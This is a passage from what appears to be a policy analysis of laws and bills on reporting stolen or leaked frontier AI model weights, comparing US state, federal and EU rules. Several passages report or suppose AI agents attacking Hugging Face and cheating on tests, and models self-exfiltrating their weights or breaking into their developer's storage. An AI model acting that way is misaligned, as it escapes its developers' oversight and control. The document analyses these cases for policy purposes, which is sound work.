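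The change also extends the 24-hour emergency duty to some thefts that have not yet injured anyone, which the state laws' duty does not cover. Obernolte's bill would count such a theft as an incident, so if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours from discovering it to tell a law enforcement agency.

In other cases the developer would have to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. Like the state laws, the bill requires only a few facts: the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation, such as an estimate of how much data had left.

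The clause on weights has no minimum level of seriousness. If an engineer opened a weight file out of curiosity, without the approval company rules required, that would arguably be unauthorised access, and the company would have three days to report it. The Under Secretary has no express power to exempt trivial cases, though officials could decide not to pursue them.

The bill also drops the harm condition for "loss of control" of a frontier model. Under this rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face whether or not the agents had reached any weights, though California's emergency office judged the attack to be below the state's threshold. But the bill does not define loss of control, and a company could argue that it still controls agents that cheat on a test if it can shut them down.

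As in the states, a cloud provider or licensee that lost a copy of the weights would have no duty to report it, and the developer's 72-hour reporting period would start only when the developer learned of the loss.

### Penalties and confidentiality

Under the bill, a developer that broke the reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is the same maximum as in California, but the bill counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so a company that reported a theft 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. The penalty applies to any frontier developer, while the fines in the state laws apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

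The Under Secretary would have to protect incident reports and show them only to staff who needed them. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive them. Sharing the reports would help states whose own reporting laws the bill displaces, but it could put sensitive details about a developer's security in many more offices.

The bill exempts independent verifiers' assessments from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but not incident reports. The Act's existing exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information would probably cover much of a report on stolen weights. A company's lawyers would still prefer an explicit exemption, like those in California, New York and Illinois law.

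### Security, audits and emergency orders

Large developers would have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework that covers the cybersecurity protecting "nonpublic model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. "Nonpublic" is clearer than the states' term, "unreleased", because a closed model's weights stay nonpublic even when millions of people use the model, and probably also when the developer licenses a copy to a customer.

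The bill sets no minimum level of security, but it would give the Under Secretary 180 days to issue minimum requirements for the frameworks, including the part on weights. Those requirements might cover only what a company has to describe, or they might also specify which attackers its defences must withstand. This is open to dispute because the bill authorises minimum requirements "for frontier AI frameworks" and does not mention requirements for the security itself.

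A developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition would cover some heavily funded start-ups whose revenue is too low for the states' definition. Large developers would need an annual independent audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. The auditor would see unredacted records but might have to read them on the company's premises without taking notes. The company would publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

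The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess whether the company's framework is good enough, while an auditor checks whether the company followed it. The verifier would report at least every six months. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident, so a theft of weights could lead to an outside review of the security that failed.

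The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could tie an order to specified security measures, for example by barring a company from running a model until it had fixed a vulnerability in its weight storage. The bill lists "storage" among the activities that can create a catastrophic risk, but emergency orders cover only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary might therefore be unable to act against a company that had stopped using a dangerous model but left the files badly protected.

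An order would also do little about a copy that had already been leaked or stolen. It would cover models made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them, which would not normally include a thief.

### What would happen to the state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would largely replace the states' reporting rules for weights. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. Incident reporting expressly covers "unauthorized access to or exfiltration of model weights".

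California could argue that its duty is not "new" because it has applied since January 2026. The wording gives this argument some support, but a court would probably reject it because it would leave the ban on enforcing existing laws with little effect. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, so a state law requiring every company to report computer break-ins could remain enforceable, even if the stolen files were weights.

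The ban on state laws has no delayed start, but the Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to set up the system through which developers file their 72-hour reports. Until that system is ready, a developer might not have to report a theft to either a state or the Commerce Department. The separate duty to tell law enforcement about emergencies within 24 hours does not depend on the new system, so it would still apply during this period.

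The ban is also broader than the federal duty. It covers reports about any "AI model", while the bill requires reports only about models above 10^26 operations. A state therefore could not require AI developers to report the theft of a smaller model, even one trained specifically on dangerous biological data.

The Trump administration has already tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois enacted its own AI law in July 2026. Developers still have to follow all three state laws unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

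### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the U.S. House in June 2026. The bill gives developers seven days to report an incident instead of three, but it covers more of the problems that can occur before a theft succeeds. It also omits the harm condition.

The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and only those developers would have to report. Because the bill has no computing threshold, it could cover a small but dangerous model that such a threshold would miss. Until the Secretary decides, nobody can say exactly which companies the bill would cover.

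An attempted theft is reportable if the developer "reasonably assesses" that it had a credible prospect of success. This excludes the constant failed logins that any large company sees, but it also leaves the first judgement to the developer, which may be tempted to conclude that its defences were never in danger. For example, if its security team shut out an intruder who had reached a server next to the weight store, the developer could treat the incident as a near-success or as proof that its defences worked.

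Moran's bill also covers behaviour "suggesting" that a model is trying to copy out weights on its own, so the attempt does not have to succeed. It is less clear whether the bill covers attempts made during safety tests, because the relevant clause ends with the words "outside of a testing environment". If those words describe where the weights are going, a model that tried to send its weights out of a test would trigger a report. If they describe where the behaviour happens, nothing a model does in a test would be reportable under this clause. The first reading seems slightly better, because the bill has an explicit exception for tests designed to provoke deception or resistance to shutdown, and that exception does not apply to the clause on weights.

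The bill's most unusual provision requires developers to report near misses. A near miss is an event that was reasonably likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk, but was prevented only by something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards. The bill's examples of such causes include a third party's conduct, a user's lack of ability or intent, and "other fortuity". If an engineer left the weights in a public folder for a week and nobody downloaded them, the company might have to report it. If the company's own limit on outgoing data stopped a thief, the event would not be a near miss, though it could still be a credible attempt.

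A report would have to describe, as far as the company knew, any suspected attacker, the method of attack and the safeguard that failed. That is much more than the FRONTIER Act requires at first. The company would update its report as it learned more. The Secretary would have to require faster reports of anything that posed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. After receiving one of these, the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs.

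| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report | Any frontier developer | Developers that the Commerce Department designates |
| To whom | New Under Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours, to law enforcement | Faster, on a schedule the Secretary sets |
| Failed theft | If the thief gained access to the weights | If it had a credible prospect of success |
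| Disaster averted by luck | No separate duty | Reportable if the risk was serious |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, per day | $2 million per violation, per day |
| State reporting laws | Mostly blocked | Left in place |

### Can the government use a report against the company?

Moran's bill is meant to encourage honest reports by limiting the consequences for the company that files them. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company, or obtain it through the courts for that purpose. The same protection would cover documents created only to prepare the report. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it. Neither the federal Freedom of Information Act nor state records laws could force its release.

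Suppose a company reports that its model weights were stolen because it had switched off a rule requiring two people to approve every transfer of them. California's attorney general could not use that report to seek a penalty against the company for breaking its published framework. The protection covers only the report, so the attorney general could still seek a penalty using the same fact from another source, such as a whistleblower or an auditor.

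The limits on using these reports have exceptions for responding to a danger and for enforcing the reporting duty. An agency could use a report to warn other developers about the same attack, or to punish the company for filing late. The ban on using reports "to regulate" the company is harder to apply. If five reports showed the same weakness, Commerce could use them to deal with the immediate threat, but a developer might object if the department then based a lasting security rule on them. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable limits, so its reports could help prosecutors and regulators more, but could also give companies more reason to admit as little as possible.

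### Prospects in the new Congress

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce them under new numbers, possibly with new wording. The 180-day periods for writing rules would start only after a bill became law.

Democrats won both houses in November, so Republicans, including Obernolte and Moran, will no longer control the House committees that decide which bills move. This hurts the FRONTIER Act less than it otherwise would, because it has a Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Trahan as arguing that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". She said this while the administration was refusing to publish its voluntary framework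 for reviewing new models. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework covers the security of weights.

The ban on state laws may be the hardest part to pass. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That vote is an imperfect guide because the FRONTIER Act, unlike the moratorium, offers a federal reporting duty in return. But a Democratic majority has less reason to give up laws that Democratic governors have signed, and developers have less reason to support a federal duty on top of the state ones. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

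### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the December announcement lists as SpaceX. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which sets out its terms in detail, each company agreed to four layers of control:

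- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the others' reports

None of these terms requires a company to secure its weights or report an incident to the government. The reports go to the company's own board. On cybersecurity, the controls cover the danger that a model will hack something or help somebody hack, but not the danger that somebody will hack the developer.

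In the Accord, the companies promised controls to stop their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems. This promise would cover self-exfiltration by a model that broke into its developer's weight store, but not the copying of the same files by a human spy. An outside auditor might examine whether the controls against such a break-in by a model worked.

The Accord is voluntary and its terms include no penalty for breaking it, though The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes Trump calling it "almost like a constitution, in a way". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to write its steps into law over time. A law containing only those steps would require audits but would not require anyone to report a theft.

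The absence of Amazon and Microsoft from the Accord matters more for model weights than for most of the other subjects it covers. Both companies' cloud services host other developers' models, so a thief might find a copy of the weights on their machines. An auditor could examine how a signatory's cloud provider protects that copy, but only if the signatory had included that protection among the controls to audit.

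In December the six companies agreed on dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, they committed to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. They also committed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee by then. These pledges are voluntary too, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could include protecting weights among its "technical safety controls", but the commitments do not require it to.

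The White House's earlier *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), from the Biden administration, were more specific. Companies promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights, limit access to staff who needed it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. All the signatories of the 2026 Accord except Musk's company had made these commitments. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than the company's best at the time, and did not require anyone to tell the government about a theft.

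The 2023 commitments may still apply, since the companies intended them to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. A company could argue that the state laws have already replaced them. Whether they still apply has little practical effect, because the commitments, like the Accord, contain no penalties.

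## Do older laws on breaches, trade secrets and exports cover stolen weights?

Of the older American laws that might apply to stolen weights, securities law is the most likely to make a theft public. A listed company must tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, even if nobody has been hurt. A pending federal rule may also require some developers to report a theft to the government confidentially. Trade secret and export laws can punish the thief, but they don't require the victim to tell anyone.

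### When a theft matters to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the four-day rule in 2023. A company with listed shares must file a public notice, Form 8-K, describing the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. The company can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper its response.

The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be long after discovery. It must decide "without unreasonable delay", but the rule sets no number of days. The SEC warned companies not to wait for a complete investigation, and said a company whose "crown jewels" are affected may know enough to decide early. A developer that knew somebody had copied its best model would find it hard to justify weeks of deliberation. A delay would be easier to justify if its logs showed only a break-in and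 an unexplained transfer.

The SEC's definition of an incident suits weights well because it covers any unauthorised occurrence on systems the company owns or uses that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on them. That includes copying and tampering, and probably self-exfiltration. The SEC also counts accidental exposure. The systems a company "uses" include its cloud provider's, but probably not those of a licensee running its own copy of the weights, so a leak like Mistral's might fall outside the rule.

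Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When the consequences are uncertain, as they would be soon after a theft, courts weigh both their likelihood and their size. Financial loss can make an incident material, and so can harm to a company's reputation, customer relationships or competitive position.

The same theft could be material to one company and not to another. Anthropic depends almost entirely on selling access to its models, so the theft of its best one would probably be material. Its lawyers could point out that a thief would struggle to compete on price and that the copy would soon be out of date, but they would have to explain why investors wouldn't care that a rival or a foreign state had the company's main asset. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they could more easily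 argue that a theft wasn't material. Microsoft's cloud also holds other developers' models, so if a thief took OpenAI's weights from its machines, Microsoft would have to judge whether the theft mattered to its own investors.

A developer could also reasonably call a theft immaterial if the stolen model was a test version, trained on biological data, that it never meant to sell. It would then have no duty to tell investors about the theft, even though the model might be its most dangerous. The rule does not apply to developers without listed shares or other registered securities.

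Companies sometimes disclose an intrusion before they know whether it is material. In January 2024 Microsoft reported that state-backed hackers had got into senior executives' email, before deciding whether the incident was material. Seven weeks later it added that the hackers had used what they found to reach some of its source code. A company whose weights were stolen might likewise report a break-in first and the theft later.

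The US Attorney General can delay a filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by another 30, then by 60 more in extraordinary national security cases. AT&T received two delays in 2024 after hackers took call records covering nearly all its mobile customers, and it disclosed the theft about 12 weeks after learning of it. The theft of a frontier model could also qualify, for instance if investigators did not want a foreign state to know they had noticed it. But the risk has to come from the disclosure itself, so a company cannot get a delay just because the stolen model is dangerous.

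### Anthropic's prospectus

The four-day rule now applies to Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Its prospectus had a long risk section (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*), but press coverage concentrated on harm from the models themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Associated Press, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*, 2026).

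A warning in a prospectus that theft could happen does not report a theft, and it can mislead investors if one has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet because its filings had described a security failure as only a risk after the company had discovered one. Anthropic would have faced the same legal risk if it had sold shares while hiding a theft that mattered to investors.

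The share sale is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's management knew of no material theft in November, but it provides no evidence about thefts the company had missed or judged immaterial. In its first annual report, due in early 2027, Anthropic must also describe how it manages cybersecurity risks and say whether earlier incidents have materially affected it.

### Are weights personal data?

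Every US state requires companies to notify people when somebody steals certain personal data about them. These laws typically cover a name combined with something like a Social Security number, a bank account number or medical details. Model weights are not normally personal data in this sense, so a company could have its best model stolen and not have to notify anyone under these laws.

A model that has memorised personal details is a harder case. Researchers have got language models to repeat names, addresses and phone numbers from their training data, and a company might fine-tune a model on patients' records. Under California's main privacy law, personal information can now exist in AI systems "capable of outputting" it. But the legislature did not change the narrower definition in the state's breach-notification law at the same time. A regulator would probably have to show that the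 thief could extract one of the kinds of data listed in that definition, about identifiable residents. That would be easier with a hospital's fine-tuned model than with a general chatbot.

Notification is more likely if the intruder also takes customer records. California gives a company 30 days to notify affected residents, and if it notifies more than 500 people, it must also send a sample of the letter to the state's attorney general. The letter has to describe the personal data but need not mention the weights, so officials could learn of the break-in without learning that the thief also took a model.

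### The critical infrastructure rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting duties depend on a final rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

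Once the rule takes effect, a covered organisation will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident from when it reasonably believes the incident has occurred. It will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment, which could include money paid to stop a thief from publishing a model.

It is not yet certain whether the rule will cover AI developers. The Act applies to organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA delays cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure*. The sectors include information technology but not AI. The 2024 proposal would have covered almost any company in these sectors that was too large to count as a small business, and some smaller ones, such as those that sold IT services to the federal government. It would probably have covered the leading AI developers.

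The final rule could be narrower, since many commenters asked CISA to reduce the proposal's scope. CISA also held town halls in June 2026 to gather more views, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) treated the meetings as a sign of changes to come.

A theft would also have to be serious enough to be reportable. Under the proposal, one type of reportable incident was a "substantial" loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems. Copying a frontier model would arguably cause a substantial loss of confidentiality. The proposal separately covered unauthorised access to a company's private information through a compromised cloud provider or supplier, which would be relevant to the many developers that keep their weights in other companies' data centres.

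Reports under CIRCIA would go to CISA, not to the public. The Act exempts them from public records laws and limits how regulators can use them against the company, much as Moran's AI bill would.

A developer can already report a theft to CISA voluntarily. On 9 November the agency introduced a more detailed form, which includes a question about whether the incident involved an insider threat. Mascellino notes that a federal programme can protect voluntary reports from disclosure. A developer worried about publicity might therefore prefer reporting to CISA over using California's portal, where a report of a harmless theft is less certain to stay confidential.

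### What prosecutors must prove

Federal law protects information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't have it. A closed model's weights usually meet both conditions, though a company that left them in a public folder might fail the first.

To convict someone of stealing a trade secret, prosecutors must prove that the person knowingly took it without permission and intended it to economically benefit someone other than the owner. They must also prove that the person intended the theft to injure the owner or knew it would. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

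Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count. Prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, but they do not have to prove that the benefit was economic.

These laws fit theft by a corrupt employee better than some other cases. An activist who published a model out of principle could dispute that the theft was meant for anyone's economic benefit, although prosecutors might reply that the activist knew companies would use the model. If a model copied its own weights out, there might be no human thief to charge.

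### The Ding case

The Linwei Ding case shows how much an espionage charge depends on proof of intent. Ding took hundreds of Google's confidential documents on AI chip technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited documents with plans to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform for China's needs. Ding had also applied to a Chinese government-sponsored talent programme.

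In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. According to Courthouse News, Judge Vince Chhabria had already ruled that the espionage law can apply even if no foreign government sponsored the theft and the thief disclosed the secrets to no one.

Even on that reading, prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, so Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage charges in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were "affiliated with the government".

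The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the size of the fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, while Business Today gives $25,000.

The ruling does not bind other courts, but it suggests that somebody who stole weights to start a company in China might face only the theft charge. Prosecutors would need stronger evidence of a link to the state, such as messages to officials, than an application to a talent programme. The sentence was far below the ten-year maximum, so it may do little to deter a thief who expects a frontier model to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

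The victim of either crime has no duty to report it. Charges can make a theft public, but often long afterwards. Ding began copying files in May 2022, according to the indictment, and the public learned of it when prosecutors announced the charges in March 2024. A developer can also sue the thief, which would normally reveal the theft, but it can choose not to. OpenAI's executives decided not to tell the FBI about the 2023 breach of the company's messaging system, and trade secret law did not require them to.

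### The export control that Commerce never enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first export control on model weights as part of its *AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule added an entry to the export control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad unless an exception applied. The rule also covered some weights produced outside the United States. It did not control open-weight models.

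On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce sent a planned replacement to the White House in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

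The Commerce Department formally rescinded the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the rescission also removed the entry for weights.

The new rule controls chips instead. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule could slow a Chinese company that wants to train a frontier model on rented chips, but it would do little to stop one from running a stolen copy, which might need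 only a few dozen chips.

### Other controls on sending weights abroad

Sending weights abroad may still be illegal even if the control list has no entry for them. Exporters can send unlisted American technology to most countries without a licence, but they need one for embargoed countries, certain military users and companies on Commerce's Entity List. An employee who sent a closed model's weights to Z.ai, which Commerce added to the Entity List in January 2025, could therefore break export law as well as trade secret law. Handing over an encryption key can also require a licence if the sender knows it will give the recipient access to controlled technology.

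The export rules may cover stolen weights, depending on whether weights count as "technology." Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and the architecture together make up the whole working model. But the rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and it's unclear which item a general chatbot's weights are needed for. The entry that Commerce removed in November avoided this problem by naming the weights directly.

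Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first consulting the public. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or letting any foreign person use them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented and noted that Commerce had not previously treated remote access to cloud software as an export. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order.

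Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models four days later (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Most of the legal doubts concerned customers who send prompts and never see the weights. A similar letter about the weight files would probably be easier to defend, since anyone who received the files would have the model itself.

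Even under a clear export control on weights, the government would not learn of most thefts, because thieves do not apply for licences. A developer that has broken the export rules can reduce its penalty by disclosing the violation to Commerce, but disclosure is voluntary. If a hacker copies a developer's weights, the developer may have no violation of its own to disclose.

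## Should a theft be reportable before anyone is hurt?

A developer should probably have to report a theft of frontier model weights as soon as it has good reason to believe one has happened. A warning is most useful in the first months after a theft, and investigators may never trace a later injury to the stolen copy. Critics of early reporting worry that reports will be trivial or mistaken, that their contents will leak, and that companies will stop looking for thefts. These concerns are good reasons to limit which events must be reported and what a report contains, but waiting for an injury would address few of them.

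### One theft under every rule

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a closed frontier model on 1 March 2027. The developer is a large, listed American company that sells the model in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. On 22 March it finds strong signs of the theft, including a hijacked administrator account and an outgoing transfer big enough to hold the whole model. The copy spreads and somebody fine-tunes it. On 22 November, a poisoner who got advice from the fine-tuned version kills one person. The police find that version on the poisoner's computer, and on 1 December the developer matches it to its own weights.

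The table shows what the developer would have to file. The last three rows assume that the pending federal rule on critical infrastructure (CIRCIA) covers AI developers, that Congress has passed each House bill unchanged, and that each bill's reporting system is ready. The FRONTIER Act would also block most of the state duties.

| Rule | Recipient | After the signs on 22 March | After the match on 1 December |
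| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing | Report by 16 December |
| New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Nothing | Report by 4 December |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency agency and Attorney General | Nothing | Report by 4 December |
| EU, company that signed the Code | AI Office | Report by 27 March, then updates every four weeks | Report by 11 December |
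| EU, company that did not sign | AI Office | Open to dispute | Report "without undue delay" |
| US securities law | SEC and the public | Notice within four business days of judging the theft material | Amended or new notice, if the news is material |
| CIRCIA (pending) | CISA | Report by 25 March | Prompt update |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Report by 25 March | Probably only an amendment |
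| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Report by 29 March | Update, with no fixed deadline |

Under current law, the developer might have to tell its shareholders about the theft in the spring, but it would not have to tell California's emergency planners until mid-December. It could dispute whether even the December reports were required by arguing that the poisoner would have succeeded without the model. If the police thought that somebody else was about to use the model in the same way, the developer would have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority.

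From March to December, California did not require the developer to report the theft. However, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. If the company announced in June that its protections for weights had worked, it could face a penalty for that statement.

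The EU's March deadline depends on reading the Code of Practice as covering a theft that has hurt nobody. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* reads it that way, listing the exfiltration of weights as a serious incident alongside deaths. The company would have to submit up to eight updates before December, unless it resolved the incident sooner. In December it might object that the derivative was no longer its own model, but the Code also covers a model's indirect involvement in a death.

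### Changing one fact

Three other versions of the story would produce quite different results.

| Event | The three state laws | EU Code | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guards stop an insider with a copy | Not reportable | Probably reportable | Doubtful | Reportable |
| An engineer publishes the weights by mistake | Not reportable unless somebody is hurt | Probably reportable | Probably reportable once a stranger downloads them | Reportable |
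| A model opens its own weights in a test and tries to send them out | Reportable only if it deceived its developer and raised catastrophic risk | Reportable | Probably reportable | Probably reportable |

Suppose an employee with permission to open the weight files copies them to a drive, and guards find it at the exit. The FRONTIER Act, Obernolte's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers unauthorised access and exfiltration. The developer could argue that neither occurred, because the employee's access was authorised and no copy left the developer's control. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act covers attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, which this attempt plainly had. An official could learn a lot from this case because the developer has the thief, the drive and the method, whereas after most successful thefts it would have only logs.

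Accidental publication is legally difficult because nobody broke in. Moran's bill, also in the U.S. House of Representatives, deals with this by covering evidence that weights have been "materially compromised", however that happened. But a report would probably do little to contain the leak, because takedown requests need to go out within hours and officials might well read about it online before a 72-hour report arrived.

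Suppose a model finds a password during a test of its hacking skills, opens its own weight files and starts to upload them, but a limit on outgoing traffic stops the upload. The EU Code's definition of exfiltration includes access "by the model itself", so the five-day reporting period would start even though the upload failed. The FRONTIER Act does not require unauthorised access to be by a person. The clause on weights in Moran's bill is ambiguous about tests, but another clause covers attempts to "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". That second clause exempts behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, but a test of hacking skills is not normally designed to make a model break into its developer's own storage.

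OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation, but its proposal might not cover a model that tries to copy its weights out of OpenAI's own network. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor for conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This describes the attack on Hugging Face well, but a model copying out its own weights might never touch a third party's controls. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that get around internal security, but a duty to prevent such behaviour doesn't require developers to report it.

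### Why an early warning is worth more

Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so a report mainly helps people prepare. Other developers could search their logs for the same intruder. Software makers could use the original model to find and fix flaws before somebody used the copy to exploit them, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could check suspicious orders more closely. These steps have to happen before an attack to do much good.

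Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months on most tests. If the stolen model was new in March and that gap held, open-weight models would match it at many tasks between July and October. The state reports in December would then arrive after the thief had lost most of the advantage that made the theft dangerous. The reports would still be useful where defences take years to build, as in biology.

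A harm condition also works only if somebody connects the injury to the theft, which would have been very hard if the poisoner had deleted the model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) reduces this problem slightly by making companies look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must keep their records for at least five years. The state laws require no similar search, so a developer that never looked for injuries would be less likely to discover one it had to report.

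California required reports partly to get early warning. Its legislature found that timely reporting was essential to keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A rule that delays the report of a theft until someone is dead or injured is poorly suited to that purpose.

Reports are also meant to supply evidence for future laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes this as the law's answer to the dilemma between acting too early, which could entrench bad policies, and acting too late, which could leave people exposed. It concludes that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. The present rule will supply almost no information on stolen or leaked weights, since nobody has publicly documented a death caused by a stolen frontier model.

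### Near misses in other industries

SB 53's findings cite *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study for the governor. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the study suggested that the state could create a public registry of AI incidents like those for aviation and pharmaceuticals. Both industries have a broader idea of what counts as an incident.

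A plane crash in 1974 showed the value of reporting near misses. That December, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the regulator that licenses them. It has since collected more than two million reports. Nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented, because the reports are voluntary and both aircraft and training improved over the same period.

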